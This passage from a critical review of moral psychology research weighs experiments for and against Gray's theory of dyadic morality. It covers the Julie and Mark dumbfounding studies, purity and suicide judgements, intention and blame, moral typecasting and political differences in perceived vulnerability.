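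The effects are small, at eight or nine points on a 200-point scale compared with reading nothing. Many people also dropped out between surveys, with 795 taking the first and 466 the second. These counts include people the researchers later removed for failing attention checks. All the participants were Americans recruited online in 2018, and Jansson and Strimling call for tests in other countries.

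Gray's group has a reasonable reply, because many of the binding arguments mention harm. One warns that an affair betrays "your closest ally", and another that extremist speech threatens the stability of society. Perhaps these arguments moved conservatives but not liberals because only conservatives saw the marriage or the nation as a victim. The group's own research fits this reading. In *Liberals and Conservatives See Different Victims*, beliefs about vulnerability usually explained the link between politics and moral judgement better than the foundations did. The individualising arguments mix harm with fairness, so their success can't be credited to harm alone. The experiment gives good evidence that people hold different moral concerns, which both camps accept, but it can't show whether those concerns have separate psychological mechanisms.

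### Health behaviours and the direction of cause

*The Theory of Dyadic Morality*, the group's 2018 statement, predicts causation in both directions between harm and wrongness, and a survey taken at one moment cannot test either prediction by itself. In *Health Behaviors Are Moralized When Perceived to Cause Harm* (2025), Pratt, Rosenfeld and colleagues, including Gray, ran surveys and then experiments to find out when people start to treat health as a question of right and wrong rather than personal preference.

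The researchers developed questions about three kinds of harm from poor health: harm to oneself, harm to other people and harm to society. In a survey of 700 Americans, only perceived harm to other people predicted how far participants saw health as a moral issue when all three were analysed together. It accounted for a quarter of the variation. General sensitivity to disgust made no significant difference. In a further survey of 196 people, harm to others predicted moral concern about seven of eight issues, including smoking, exercise and flu vaccination. The exception was access to health insurance, where only harm to oneself predicted moral concern.

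This is mixed evidence for the theory. People who use a two-party template should give special weight to harming somebody else, and participants did, although they agreed most strongly that poor health harms oneself. However, Gray and Schein have explained conservative morality partly by perceived harm to the self and to society. Pratt and colleagues had expected both to matter here, but neither did, except on the insurance question.

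The wording of the questions also inflates the main result. In the scale for harm to others, one item says that unhealthy people "set a harmful example for those around them", and another says that they tend to act harmfully towards other people. Someone who agrees has already criticised unhealthy people morally, so it is unsurprising that they then call health a moral issue.

The first experiment avoids this problem by changing the facts of a story. Another 196 participants read about Jordan, who goes to a crowded festival while ill. In some versions Jordan's illness was extremely contagious, and in others a doctor had said it posed no risk to anyone. Jordan either looked normal or had oozing boils and rashes. Contagion made participants much more likely to see the behaviour as a moral issue and accounted for 34 per cent of the variation in their ratings. The boils had almost no effect,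 even though a pilot study had confirmed people found them disgusting.

In the last experiment, 282 people read about someone called Jordan starting or stopping a sleeping medication, which hardly anyone regards as a moral issue. They then read that the choice caused, or prevented, 2,000 traffic deaths a year. Pratt and colleagues report that linking the behaviour to harm led participants to see it as a moral issue. The same people answered before and after reading about the deaths, so they could easily see what had changed and may have guessed what the researchers expected.

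These experiments are better evidence for dyadic comparison than any of the correlations, since the researchers changed the harm and moral concern followed. But they don't isolate harm completely, because a contagious person who goes to a festival also breaks a familiar rule about staying at home, while a person who poses no risk doesn't. Another limitation is that participants rated whether the behaviour was a moral issue, which is not quite the same as condemning it. Both experiments also added harm to fairly ordinary behaviour. Haidt and his supporters can accept that this creates moral concern, because care is one of their moral foundations, and still maintain that people condemn other acts without perceiving any harm.

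## Experiments on acts described as harmless

The best-known act of this kind comes from a short story that Haidt used in his research. Julie and Mark, a brother and sister, are travelling in France during their summer holiday from college. One night, alone in a cabin near the beach, they decide it would be fun to have sex. Julie is already taking the pill, and Mark uses a condom as well. They both enjoy it, but they decide not to do it again, and they keep the night a secret, which makes them feel even closer. Haidt then asks readers whether it was OK for them to have sex.

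Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015), in *The curious tale of Julie and Mark*, describe how Haidt and two colleagues tested the story in 2000 on 31 undergraduates at the University of Virginia. An interviewer played devil's advocate and answered each objection with a detail from the story. Students who worried about inbreeding heard about the contraception, and those who worried about the siblings' feelings heard that no harm was done. Only 20 per cent approved at the start and 32 per cent at the end. Many of the others finished by saying something like "I don't know, I can't explain it, I just know it's wrong." Haidt's team called this moral dumbfounding, which means stubbornly keeping a moral judgement without reasons to support it.

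Haidt attributed the result to revulsion: people feel it, know at once that the act is wrong, and only then look for reasons. In his account, they mention harm because it is a respectable reason, but they can still condemn the act without it, so harm cannot have been what made them condemn it. This argument seriously threatens the theory of dyadic morality, because people still condemn the act when the story seems to remove the harm. However, the argument works only if participants believe that the act in the story is harmless.

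### Whether participants believed the story

Royzman and colleagues checked this in three studies. In the first, 24 students read the story and rated how believable its claims were, from 0 to 100. On average, they believed that the siblings would keep their secret (83), but not that the sex would leave the relationship undamaged (25) or that it would have no bad consequences for the siblings and those close to them (20). The researchers had not asked these students whether the act was wrong, so the students were not defending a verdict they had just given.

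The second study repeated Haidt's interview, with some changes, on 28 other students. Of these, 21 disapproved of the siblings' behaviour. The interviewer told 19 of the 21 that no harm had occurred or would occur, and none of them changed their mind. During the interview, 15 appeared dumbfounded, saying that they had no strong reason but just felt the behaviour was wrong. Yet all 21 then said they could not believe that there would be no bad consequences. When the researchers asked students why they had withdrawn reasons that they still believed, most said they had felt pressured or had thought they were supposed to assume that the story was true. Royzman and colleagues conclude that the interview changed what people were willing to say but hardly changed what they believed.

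For the third study, 53 students filled in surveys several weeks apart. The researchers counted students as lacking reasons only if they believed both that the siblings had done no harm and that harmless acts are acceptable. Fourteen students met this standard, and four of them had condemned the siblings. In interviews, one of the four said he had only been reporting what society thinks, one withdrew her condemnation, and one gave up the principle that harmless acts are acceptable, which left one dumbfounded student out of 53. Students who doubted that the siblings' relationship would survive intact were much more likely to condemn the act, and disgust made no significant difference once the researchers controlled for this doubt.

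The samples are small and consist entirely of students on psychology courses, but Haidt's was also small and equally unrepresentative. The lecture notes *Moral Dumbfounding* describe his original study as unpublished, which is another reason not to rely heavily on it. McHugh and colleagues reported percentages higher than one in 53 for the same story, but they used a looser standard, counting people whose judgement did not match their beliefs about harm.

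Gray's group cites these studies in support of the theory of dyadic morality. The studies do remove Haidt's best evidence, but they support the theory less than they first appear to. To estimate how common dumbfounding is, Royzman and colleagues set aside everyone who thought that breaking a moral norm for fun is wrong even if nobody is harmed. This was reasonable, because such people have a reason for condemning the siblings. But they made up 42 per cent of the third sample, and they are the people the theory has to explain. In the second study, too, 10 of the 21 critics volunteered a reason based on rules, for example that incest is inherently immoral.

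The researchers asked the people who believed in such rules to justify them, and about 71 per cent mentioned bad consequences for people in general. Gray's group can take this as a sign that harm underlies the rules. Haidt's camp can answer that anyone defending a rule will look for something useful it does. The studies can't settle this because the participants still perceived harm in the act, so the test that Haidt's story was meant to provide is still missing.

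### How quickly people see a victim

Royzman and colleagues accept that some of their participants may have expected harm because they already thought the act was wrong. The theory's term for this is dyadic completion. In *The Myth of Harmless Wrongs in Moral Cognition*, Gray, Schein and Ward (2014) set out to show that it is automatic, using acts such as sexually defiling a corpse and watching animals mate in order to become aroused.

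In the first of five experiments by Gray's group, some participants had to decide under time pressure whether acts described as harmless had victims. They still saw victims, which suggests that people don't invent them by deliberate reasoning. The other experiments used implicit measures, which infer what is on people's minds from their reactions to something else. The group reported that thinking about these acts brought harm to mind and led people to perceive more suffering.

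This is evidence against one version of Haidt's account, in which people condemn an act and then search their minds for a victim. It does not show that seeing a victim causes the condemnation. Suppose that one reader of Haidt's story feels disgust, decides that the siblings did wrong, and half a second later pictures a ruined family. Another reader pictures the ruined family first and then condemns the siblings. If both have a few seconds to answer, both will report a wrong and a victim, and the experimenter will not be able to tell which came first for either reader. The experiments on implicit measures have the same limitation. The subtitle of the 2014 paper describes completion as running "from sin to suffering", and Haidt could accept a quick process that runs in that direction.

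Experiments that limit reflection by giving people a second mental task have produced different results. *Tainting the soul* (Rottman, Kelemen and Young, 2014) reports a 2007 finding by Gutierrez and Giner-Sorolla that people saw less harm in acts such as eating cloned human tissue while doing a second task. The harm they saw was also unrelated to how severely they judged the act. If people perceive harm without effort, a second task should not reduce the harm they see. *Moral Dumbfounding* quotes Haidt and Bjorklund as finding that a second task made people more dumbfounded but did not change their judgements. That result is easier to reconcile with the theory, because putting a reason into words may take effort even if perceiving harm doesn't.

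Gray's group has also tried to show that harm explains the effect of disgust. Schein, Ritter and Gray, in *Harm Mediates the Disgust-Immorality Link*, report three studies in which people condemned disgusting acts more when they perceived more harm in them. In many cases, the link between disgust and condemnation vanished when the researchers controlled for perceived harm, even for supposedly harmless acts. This pattern, called mediation, would appear if disgust made people see harm and the harm then made them condemn the act. But the link could also shrink if disgust led straight to condemnation and people then called the acts they condemned harmful, because controlling for perceived harm would also remove part of the condemnation.

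According to the blog Exploring the Problem Space, Gray and Samuel Pratt wrote in a 2025 Annual Review article that "harmless wrongs do not exist". This is a stronger claim than the group made in 2018, when it allowed for rare exceptions. Experiments on the speed of judgement cannot support the stronger claim, because a tendency to see victims quickly is compatible with any number of exceptions.

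### Suicide and the purity of the soul

Rottman and colleagues chose suicide to test whether people condemn an act because it is impure or because it is harmful. In moral psychology, an impure act contaminates or degrades something sacred, such as the body or the soul. Suicide does not fit easily into a two-party template because the same person is both the agent and the patient, but Gray's group can point to other victims. In an earlier survey by DeScioli, Gilbert and Kurzban, 71 per cent of participants said that a woman's suicide wrongs somebody, usually naming her family or the woman herself.

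In the first study, 174 Americans read eight invented obituaries. Half the participants read that each person had died by suicide and half that each had died by homicide, and the obituaries were otherwise identical. Participants rated how morally wrong the death was, how much harm it had caused and whether it had tainted the purity of the dead person's soul. For suicide, wrongness correlated at 0.64 with taint and at 0.26 with harm. When the researchers analysed the harm and taint ratings together, only taint predicted how wrong participants rated suicide, and only harm predicted how wrong they rated homicide.

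The second study addressed the objection that a tainted soul is a damaged soul. Participants separately rated harm to other people, to the person who died and to God. None of these ratings significantly predicted condemnation of suicide, while ratings of taint still did. The result held when Rottman and colleagues accounted for politics and religion, and even when they looked only at non-religious liberals. Results were similar in a further version that replaced the question about tainting the soul with one about violating the sacredness of life.

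Gray disputed the conclusion in a reply the same year, and Rottman's team answered that six studies now showed purity mattering far more than harm. The results are hard to dismiss, but they show less than the statistics suggest. On average, participants rated suicide as much more harmful than impure. If nearly everyone agrees that suicide does terrible harm, harm cannot explain why some people condemn it and others don't, even if nobody would condemn it without the harm. Oxygen likewise does not predict which houses will burn down, because every house contains it. The analysis identifies what people disagree about, which may not be everything their judgement depends on.

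Saying that suicide taints the soul is close to calling it a sin, so answers to the question about taint may express moral condemnation in religious language. Critics of Gray's group make the same complaint about ratings of harm. Rottman and colleagues did not vary how impure the suicides seemed, so they can't say whether seeing the suicides as impure led people to condemn them or the reverse.

The finding may also reflect that suicide is something people do to themselves. Across three studies, Dungan, Chakroff and Young (2017) found that people judging impure acts paid relatively more attention to what the perpetrators did to themselves, whereas people judging harmful acts paid relatively more attention to what they did to others. Purity therefore helps explain judgements of self-directed acts, which the dyadic template explains poorly. Gray's group could still say that someone who degrades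 himself is both perpetrator and victim, but the theory then loses some of the simplicity that made it attractive.

### Impure or merely strange

Gray's group also criticises research on purity more generally. Researchers have asked participants about people who eat their dog, have sex with a corpse or masturbate while cuddling a teddy bear. In *Impure or Just Weird?* (2015), Gray and Keeney argued that such studies compare familiar, serious harms with impure acts that are milder and much stranger. If participants judge the two kinds of act differently, the strangeness may be the reason. Strange behaviour breaks norms, so strangeness could also make an act seem more immoral even if its impurity has no effect.

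*The Problem of Purity in Moral Psychology*, a later review by Gray and three colleagues, found about nine different meanings of purity in the research, from respecting God to avoiding disgusting food. The reviewers argued that psychologists had in effect defined purity by the lack of an obvious victim, and that such a mixed collection of acts could not have a mental mechanism of its own. This is a fair criticism of how researchers have used the word. The critic of Gray's group who wrote for SPSP made a similar complaint about the group's use of "harm". The critic accused the group of a "bait-and-switch" because it relies on a weak claim, in which harm can be personal, institutional or spiritual, while its larger conclusions need a strong one.

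Researchers can't easily replace the strange stories with ordinary ones. Exploring the Problem Space asks why nobody uses a cheating spouse or an affair between a boss and an intern, and suggests that a version in which nobody gets hurt would be too hard to write. This seems right, and it is a problem for both camps. Familiar wrongs usually have victims, so an experimenter who wants a wrong without a victim is likely to end up with something bizarre. Gray's group can say that its theory predicts this, but for the same reason, experimenters will rarely find a familiar, victimless act to test it with.

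Experimenters can at least try to match the acts better. *Reexamining different roles of intent across moral domains* (2026) lists four ways harmful and impure acts may differ in such studies: their context, their severity, their weirdness, and whom they affect (oneself or someone else). The paper addresses reports that intention matters less when people judge impure acts, but any other comparison of the two kinds of act would need the same controls.

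### Small doses of harm and impurity

Rottman and Young (2019) compared harmful and impure acts by varying the dose. They suspected that even a trace of impurity is enough for condemnation, whereas the wrongness of a harmful act depends on how much harm it does. In three studies with 426 adults, they used the same words to vary the dose of both kinds of act. For instance, a person might throw a small or a large rock at a farm animal. The dose clearly affected how wrong the harmful acts seemed, but had much less effect on the impure ones.

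Adetula, Forscher and colleagues (2026), in *The Evaluation of Harm and Purity Transgressions in Africans*, tested this idea in five African countries. They first reanalysed the American data, because the original statistics had not allowed for differences between people, or between scenarios, in how much the dose mattered. With these differences included, one study's result was no longer significant, but the effect remained when they combined the studies. On a 100-point scale of wrongness, raising the dose changed ratings of impure acts by about 7.7 points less than ratings of harmful ones (plausible range 3.5 to 11.9).

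They then collected new data at 12 sites in Burkina Faso, Kenya, Morocco, Nigeria and Tanzania. After exclusions, 783 participants judged acts drawn from 32 scenarios, half harmful and half impure. The dose again mattered less for impure acts, with a difference of 4.63 points. This is the best recent evidence that people judge the two kinds of act differently, because the researchers planned the analysis in advance, used twice as many scenarios as either of the studies they were repeating, and went well beyond the usual American samples. The final sample was smaller than the 1,000 they had planned for, and all the participants lived in towns or cities.

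It is less certain whether the result reveals a separate concern with purity. One pair of scenarios compares bullying a colleague with using heroin. Another compares holding meetings in a room full of asbestos with masturbating with a chicken carcass. The second pair uses the same words for the dose ("occasionally" or "regularly"), but the acts are not equally strange. Meeting in that room regularly rather than occasionally also exposes people to much more asbestos, while it is unclear what further damage regular use of a chicken carcass does. If the dose changes perceived harm less for impure acts, the theory of dyadic morality also predicts the result. Rottman and Young's participants rated how harmful each act was, so researchers could check this.

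The scale may also have had too little room at the top. If participants rate having sex with a goat once at close to 100 points, they cannot rate doing it frequently much higher. The African participants rated all the acts as more wrong than the Americans had and were less affected by the dose, as one would expect if some ratings were near the limit. Adetula and colleagues recommend that future studies include moral issues that matter in African societies, since the scenarios came from research in the United States.

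### Blame without harm

The experiments on purity mostly involve sex, death and disgust, but people may also condemn harmless acts that are not disgusting. In *Mindless, Harmless, and Blameworthy*, a commentary on the 2012 target article, Pizarro and Tannenbaum (2012) argued that neither harm nor agency, as psychologists usually define them, seems necessary for blame. They praised the simplicity of the dyadic approach but thought that it could not account for several recent findings, including some from their own research in which people judged an act wrong although it clearly did no harm.

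Pizarro published an experiment of this type with Yoel Inbar and Fiery Cushman in the same year. Participants blamed people who stood to gain from others' misfortune, for example by betting that a natural disaster would occur, even though such a bet cannot cause the disaster. The researchers suggested that participants were responding to the gambler's apparent desire for the disaster.

The gambling case is a better counterexample than the incest story in one respect, because participants don't have to believe anything implausible. It also resembles the dyadic template, since it contains suffering victims and someone who seems to want them to suffer, but the gambler doesn't cause the suffering. Mild blame is unsurprising for such a partial match, but the gambler has harmed nobody by the theory's own definition. Gray's group could reply that participants imagine some damage, such as an insult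 to the survivors. An experimenter would have to ask participants whether they do.

Cutting up a flag hurts no one in the ordinary sense, so it provides another test. Royzman and colleagues gave 26 students at the University of Pennsylvania a story about a woman who cuts an old American flag into rags and cleans her bathroom with them. Only 27 per cent called this morally wrong, and only 4 per cent thought she should be punished. Most of those who did not condemn her said she had hurt nobody, while those who did talked about respect for the nation and its history. In Haidt's research in the early 1990s, well-off Philadelphians gave similarly tolerant answers, but poorer participants, especially in Brazil, often condemned the woman. American students may therefore be a poor sample for studying harmless wrongs, because they are unusually likely to accept an act that has no victim.

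Pizarro and his co-authors explained blame for the bet by what it reveals about the gambler, and judgements of character may also help to explain dumbfounding. Uhlmann and Zhu found that people had more trouble justifying their judgement of an offensive but harmless act than their judgement of a harmful one. They had significantly less trouble justifying their judgement of the person who did the offensive act. Someone who cannot say what is wrong with an act may still have a clear idea of what sort of person would do it. If so, participants in Haidt's interviews had a reason for their disapproval, but the interviewer kept asking about the act rather than the person. Gray's group could answer that a bad character is one that seems likely to hurt somebody in future. To test this, researchers would need to find out whether people still condemn the character of someone they expect never to do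 any harm.

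## Experiments on intention and on casting people as culprit or victim

Researchers measure how much each half of the dyadic template contributes to moral judgement by comparing accidents, which have a victim but no intent to harm, with failed attempts, which have the intent but no victim. They usually write four versions of one story, in which a person harms someone deliberately, harms someone by accident, tries to do harm and fails, or neither intends nor causes any harm. If people rate two versions with the same outcome differently, the difference must come from the intention.

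### Wrongness, blame and punishment

*Crime and punishment* (Cushman, 2008) describes two drunk drivers who lose control on an icy road. Hal hits a tree, and Peter hits and kills a girl. In Massachusetts, Hal could expect a $250 fine and Peter at least two and a half years in prison. Hal seems to have behaved just as wrongly as Peter, yet few people would give them the same sentence. Cushman suspected that people use different information to judge wrongness than to decide on punishment.

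He divided intention into two parts: whether the person believed the act would cause harm, and whether the person wanted it to. In one story, Jenny is welding with a partner in a sculpture class. She either wants to burn her partner's hand or doesn't, and either expects the heat to reach it or doesn't. The metal then burns the hand, or the partner happens to let go in time. These details combine into eight versions. Visitors to a research website each read eight stories with different settings and answered the same kind of question about every story. Each question was answered by 160 people. The table gives the percentage of the variation in ratings that each factor explained.

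| Question | Belief | Desire | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| How wrong was the behaviour? | 62 | 21 | 3 |
| Was it permissible or forbidden? | 63 | 21 | 3 |
| How much blame does the person deserve? | 50 | 13 | 22 |
| How much punishment? | 38 | 30 | 20 |

Whether anyone got hurt made little difference to how wrong the behaviour seemed, but it mattered a good deal for blame and punishment. Cushman averaged the ratings of each version before calculating the percentages, so they overstate how well anyone could predict a single person's answer. The percentages also depend on the stories, and outcomes might have counted for more if the victims had died.

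In a further experiment, the partner let go of Jenny's metal but then picked up another hot piece and got burned. Jenny's attempt failed just as it had before, but participants thought she deserved less blame and punishment than when nobody got burned. Their ratings of wrongness fell only slightly.

Cushman explains this with two mental processes. In one, people start from an injury and look for whoever caused it, and in the other, they start from an act and examine the mind behind it. If something else burned the partner, people looking for the cause clear Jenny. If there is no burn, they never start looking for a cause, and they judge her on her bad intention. Cushman designed the experiment to test this unlikely prediction, so the fact that it was confirmed is better evidence for two processes than the percentages are.

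A later paper, *Wrongness and Blame Judgments and Their Dynamics*, also found that causing harm matters more for blame than for wrongness, but it suggests that people may process causes together with mental states, which is not what Cushman proposed. Another, *Moral Judgments Depend on Information Presentation*, reports a recency effect, in which people give more weight to what they read last. Cushman's example puts the outcome last, which may have exaggerated its influence. But this order can't explain why the outcome mattered so much more for blame than for wrongness, because the group judging blame and the group judging wrongness read the same stories.

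Cushman's results are awkward for the theory of dyadic morality. *The prototype model of blame* argues that people use one template to judge both wrongness and blame, and that blame merely shifts their attention towards the agent's intention and away from the victim's suffering. Cushman found the opposite, that outcomes count for more in blame. Gray's group also says that blame and wrongness nearly always go together. This may be true of everyday cases, in which people who do damage usually meant to, but the two judgements differ in cases of accidents and failed attempts.

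The ratings of wrongness raise a different difficulty, because if a failed attempt seems almost as wrong as a successful one, the victim's actual suffering adds little to how wrong the act seems. Gray's group can answer, as it does about drunk driving, that observers imagine the injury. But then the perceived harm that explains wrongness would depend mostly on what the agent expected and hardly at all on what happened to the victim.

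The group has stronger evidence for its claim that people need to perceive minds to judge in this way. Gray and colleagues cite research in which adults with Asperger's syndrome, who can find it hard to work out what others are thinking, blamed people unusually heavily for accidents. In another experiment, researchers used magnetic pulses to disrupt a brain region involved in thinking about minds, and participants then paid less attention to intentions and more to consequences. This is good evidence that intention has a causal role, but every theory that gives intention a role would predict it.

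### Accidental incest

The people in Cushman's stories hurt each other. Young and Saxe (2011), in *When ignorance is no excuse*, expected intention to matter less when the act was incest. In their main comparison, one set of stories involved a cousin with a food allergy and the other involved sex with a sibling. In the accidental version of the incest story, the character doesn't know that the other person is a sibling. In the failed attempt, the character sleeps with someone they wrongly believe to be one. Each of 177 participants rated how wrong one version was, from 1 to 7, and the average ratings were:

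| | Neither | Accident | Failed attempt | Deliberate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allergy | 2.50 | 3.16 | 6.00 | 6.50 |
| Incest | 2.86 | 4.40 | 4.20 | 6.40 |

Averaged across the versions, a bad intention added 3.4 points for the allergy and only 1.7 for incest. A bad outcome added 0.6 points for the allergy and 1.9 for incest. In an earlier experiment with 241 people, ratings of accidents differed even more. Participants rated accidental harm 2.05, accidental incest 4.24, and unknowingly consuming something taboo, such as dog meat, 5.28.

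Participants might have doubted that anyone could sleep with a sibling by accident. To check, Young and Saxe asked separate groups how much the character had known, controlled and intended. The answers did not differ significantly between incest and poisoning, and participants found the two kinds of story about equally upsetting. But only about twenty people answered each question about each version, so the researchers could easily have missed a moderate difference.

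Disgust doesn't fully explain the results either. Participants judged failed attempts at incest more harshly when a fire alarm interrupted two real siblings (5.65) than when the couple had sex but turned out to be unrelated (4.20). They seem to have considered how close the character came to committing incest, which takes more thought than disgust alone. For attempts to harm someone, the reason for the failure made no difference.

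Young and Saxe suggest that rules about sex and food may mark who belongs to a group or protect people from contamination. Either way, what someone does would matter more than whether they meant to do it. Gray and colleagues, who include Young, accept the finding and propose that disgust draws attention to bodies and away from minds. This fits their view of mind perception, but it also means that intention, half of their template, counts for less in some of the acts people condemn most strongly. The experiment also shares a common weakness of research on purity, because it compares incest with an allergic reaction, which is much less strange.

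### Intention in different societies

Nearly all of these participants were Westerners. In 2016, Barrett and colleagues compared ten societies and found that the weight people gave to intention varied between them. *Are some cultures more mind-minded in their moral judgements than others?*, a later review, points out that people everywhere judge by actions and outcomes alone in some contexts. There could therefore be a society where people do so in every context.

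Young and Saxe describe research in which Jewish participants approved of someone who cares for their parents resentfully, while Christian participants thought this was hypocritical. In another study, Japanese participants gave personal intentions less weight than Americans did.

People who give intention little weight may still understand it well. Astuti and Bloch (2015), in *The causal cognition of wrong doing*, describe how people in Madagascar respond to incest. They expect catastrophe even if the couple did not know they were related, the punishment can fall on innocent people, and the whole community has to repair the damage. Yet Astuti and Bloch show that these same people take intention into account when they reason about other wrongs, and understand its role even in incest. On this account, they are thinking both about whom to blame and about the more disturbing question of what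 incest means for society.

A survey with a single scale for wrongness would combine those two concerns, so some of the variation between societies may come from how people interpret the question. The theory of dyadic morality can allow the weight of intention to vary, since a prototype needs no fixed weights, but it doesn't predict which societies will give intention more weight.

### Reading intention back from harm

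In the experiments so far, participants were told what the agent intended. In ordinary life people have to work this out, perhaps partly from the damage. The philosopher Joshua Knobe reported a famous example in 2003. A company chairman hears that a new programme will increase profits and also harm the environment. He says he doesn't care about the environment and approves the programme. Most people say he harmed the environment intentionally. If the programme will help the environment instead, and the chairman is just as indifferent, most people say he did not help it intentionally. Psychologists call this difference the side-effect effect.

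Gray and colleagues compare it to the search for a culprit in dyadic completion. In *Mental states*, Kupfer (2026) uses "backwards inference" for the more general process by which an outcome changes people's view of the agent's mind.

However, the chairman's story leaves little to infer, because readers already know what he expects and cares about, so they may disagree only about the word "intentionally". Staples and Plaks (2024), in *Observers' motivated sensitivity to stigmatized actors' intent*, mention research showing that people tend to use "intention" for someone's broader goal but "intentionally" for the action itself. Someone could therefore say that the chairman harmed the environment intentionally without thinking that harm was his aim. Myers (2022), in *Reacting to Wrongdoers*, considers another explanation, that people who think the profits depend on the damage may see it as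 a means to an end and not as a side effect.

The two versions also differ in more than suffering, since only the harmful programme breaks a norm and deserves blame. Knobe's result is good evidence that moral evaluation affects what people call intentional, but it does not show that suffering alone has this effect.

In Young and Saxe's data, everyone asked about an accidental poisoning gave the lowest possible rating, 1, for how much the character had known. Another group, asked whether the character had poisoned the co-worker intentionally, gave an average rating of 2.20. The co-worker's suffering may have made the character seem slightly guilty, but a few careless answers could also have raised the average. A better test would be to ask people about intention in a matching story in which the co-worker comes to no harm.

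### Whose intentions look worse

If people infer intention partly from other information, who the agent is may also influence them. Staples and Plaks tested this with cases of killing in which the intention was ambiguous. They separated the agent's aim (which they call distal intent) from control over the physical act (proximal intent).

The first study uses a story in which Alex wants to drown his ex-girlfriend, Linda. In one of two ambiguous versions, he is thinking about killing her, but she trips while running away, hits her head and falls into the lake. In the other, he is thinking only about untangling a rope, and when he pulls it she falls in and drowns. A third version includes both kinds of intent, and a fourth includes neither. The 397 participants, few of whom were Black, saw a photograph of Alex as either a young Black man or a young white man.

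Participants judged the Black Alex more harshly when he had the intention but Linda tripped. The difference was not significant in the other versions, and in the one with the rope it went in the opposite direction. The evidence for racial bias is fairly weak. The test of whether Alex's race changed how much his control over the act affected judgements just missed statistical significance, and the result for the version in which Linda tripped would narrowly lose significance after the usual correction for running four tests. The data also date from 2014.

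Staples and Plaks recruited 1,054 people for the second study. Participants saw social media posts by a liberal or a conservative and then read that he had killed his uncle over an inheritance. Relatively liberal participants judged the conservative more harshly than the liberal when he had controlled the act without thinking about killing, and when he had neither the aim nor the control. Staples and Plaks had predicted a difference when he had the aim but no control, as in the first study, but they report none for liberals in that case. Relatively conservative participants showed only weak trends, perhaps because most of them were close to the political centre.

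The researchers conclude that people need less evidence of intent before they condemn someone from a stigmatised group. Their measure can't quite show this, because it averages questions about intention with questions about blame. Participants who disliked the conservative could have raised his score by blaming him more, even if they thought his intentions were the same. For this reason, the study is better evidence that prejudice affects moral judgement than that it affects how people infer intentions.

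### Moral typecasting

In a theft, the thief and the victim are normally different people, since taking money from your own wallet isn't stealing. In their 2009 work on typecasting, Gray and Wegner argued that people come to expect this division beyond single acts, so that agents seem less capable of suffering and victims less capable of doing wrong.

According to Gray and colleagues, participants in the 2009 experiments thought that people who had done great good or great evil would feel less pain from an injury, and that victims would be more sensitive to pain. They were also more willing to let harm fall on heroes, even though one might expect good deeds to earn some protection. Dislike could explain why people think villains feel less pain, but not why they think the same of heroes. A simpler explanation is that people may think anyone who rescues or attacks others must be tough, without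 believing that agents and victims are separate kinds of person.

In later experiments, Gray and Wegner found that presenting oneself as a victim was a better way to escape blame than presenting oneself as a hero. People also blamed a wrongdoer less if he had suffered years earlier. *The prototype model of blame* calls such suffering "completely irrelevant", and argues that a model in which people check for causation, intention and excuses in a fixed order can't explain its effect. But participants may have thought the suffering was relevant. Someone who hears that a murderer was bullied at school by his classmates may believe that the bullying damaged his self-control, which is an ordinary excuse. To rule this out, researchers would need to use a misfortune that nobody could think affected the crime, and check that participants agreed.

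Many studies also find that people blame victims for their own misfortunes, the opposite of what typecasting predicts. Gray and colleagues reply that participants in those studies often felt uncomfortable or complicit. In one, participants blamed the victim only when the participants themselves were responsible for the suffering. In a study of torture, people who had no part in it blamed the victim less the more the victim suffered. This limit on victim-blaming is plausible, but it means typecasting applies best to observers who have nothing to feel guilty about.

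It is less clear that people can't see someone as both culprit and victim. Gray and colleagues compare typecasting to a Necker cube, a line drawing that seems to face one way or the other but never both at once. Yet the Harvard survey of minds found that people credit ordinary adults with plenty of both agency and feeling. Some participants in the research on suicide also said that a woman who kills herself wrongs herself. Gray and colleagues think suicide only seems to be an exception, partly because observers may blame whoever drove her to it.

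The experiments on past suffering also fit a weaker version of typecasting. Past suffering reduced blame without removing it, so participants may have seen the wrongdoer as partly a culprit and partly a victim. Average ratings can't distinguish this from the Necker cube version, because a group in which everyone sees a bit of both could have the same average as one in which some people see only a culprit and others only a victim. Researchers would have to ask each participant about both roles and look at the individual answers.

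## Studies of who is thought vulnerable

In the experiments on intention, researchers decided who got hurt and varied what the agent meant to do. In political arguments, however, people often disagree about whether there is a victim. When border guards detain illegal immigrants, one observer sees frightened families and another sees people facing the normal consequences of breaking the law.

Gray's group attributes such disagreements to assumptions of vulnerability, which are people's beliefs about who is open to harm. People use these beliefs to decide whether an act has a victim. Jake Womick, Emily Kubin and nine colleagues, including Gray, tested this explanation in *Liberals and Conservatives See Different Victims*.

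The paper began as a preprint with eight studies. The published version has twelve: a pilot, two supplementary studies and nine others, which had 5,941 participants in total. The sample sizes given here come from Dolan's (2026) account of the published version, *New psychology research pinpoints a key factor separating liberal and conservative morality*.

*Victimhood*, Gray and Kubin's review of research on how people perceive victims, traces the importance of vulnerability to human evolution. In 1925 the anatomist Raymond Dart described the fossil of a child from Taung in South Africa. He thought another member of its species had butchered it, and portrayed early human ancestors as ruthless killers. Later researchers found that an eagle's beak had made the marks on the fossil. The review cites an estimate that predators killed nearly 10 per cent of these ancestors each year. Living in groups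 gave people some protection from leopards but exposed them to theft and violence by their neighbours. Gray and Kubin argue that morality developed to restrain this behaviour.

This history may explain why people are quick to notice victims, but not why they disagree about whether, for example, a police officer is more vulnerable than an immigrant.

### Measuring assumptions of vulnerability

The questionnaire names a target, such as immigrants, and asks people how vulnerable it is to harm, mistreatment and victimisation. The early studies covered targets as different as children and the American flag. Participants who saw a target as more vulnerable also gave it higher moral status. Conservatives saw fetuses as especially vulnerable.

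The researchers then concentrated on four clusters of targets that often come up in American politics. They call marginalised groups "the othered". According to Chicago Booth, the University of Chicago's business school, the powerful include corporate leaders and state troopers, and the divine includes God, Jesus and holy texts. In the second study, 932 people rated three targets from each cluster, with these results:

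| Cluster | Examples | Who rates it as more vulnerable |
|---|---|---|
| The environment | The natural world | Liberals |
| The othered | Immigrants, transgender people | Liberals |
| The powerful | Police officers, chief executives | Conservatives |
| The divine | God, Jesus, holy texts | Conservatives |

The divine is an odd cluster because respondents in the Harvard survey of minds saw God as having little capacity to feel, which ought to make God hard to hurt. An atheist who gives God the lowest possible rating may do so because they don't believe God exists. American liberals are on average less religious than conservatives, so the political difference could come from disbelief.

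The researchers repeated the study with 1,832 religious Americans to check the findings. These participants rated the divine as more vulnerable than the earlier sample had, but liberals and conservatives still differed in the same ways. Disbelief is therefore unlikely to explain the whole gap, though religious liberals and conservatives may have different ideas of God.

Participants might have been reacting only to politically loaded words such as "immigrants" and "police". Another 403 people therefore read general definitions of the four clusters with no examples, and the political differences remained. This is a useful check, though people who read a definition of powerful people can easily think of police officers and executives themselves.

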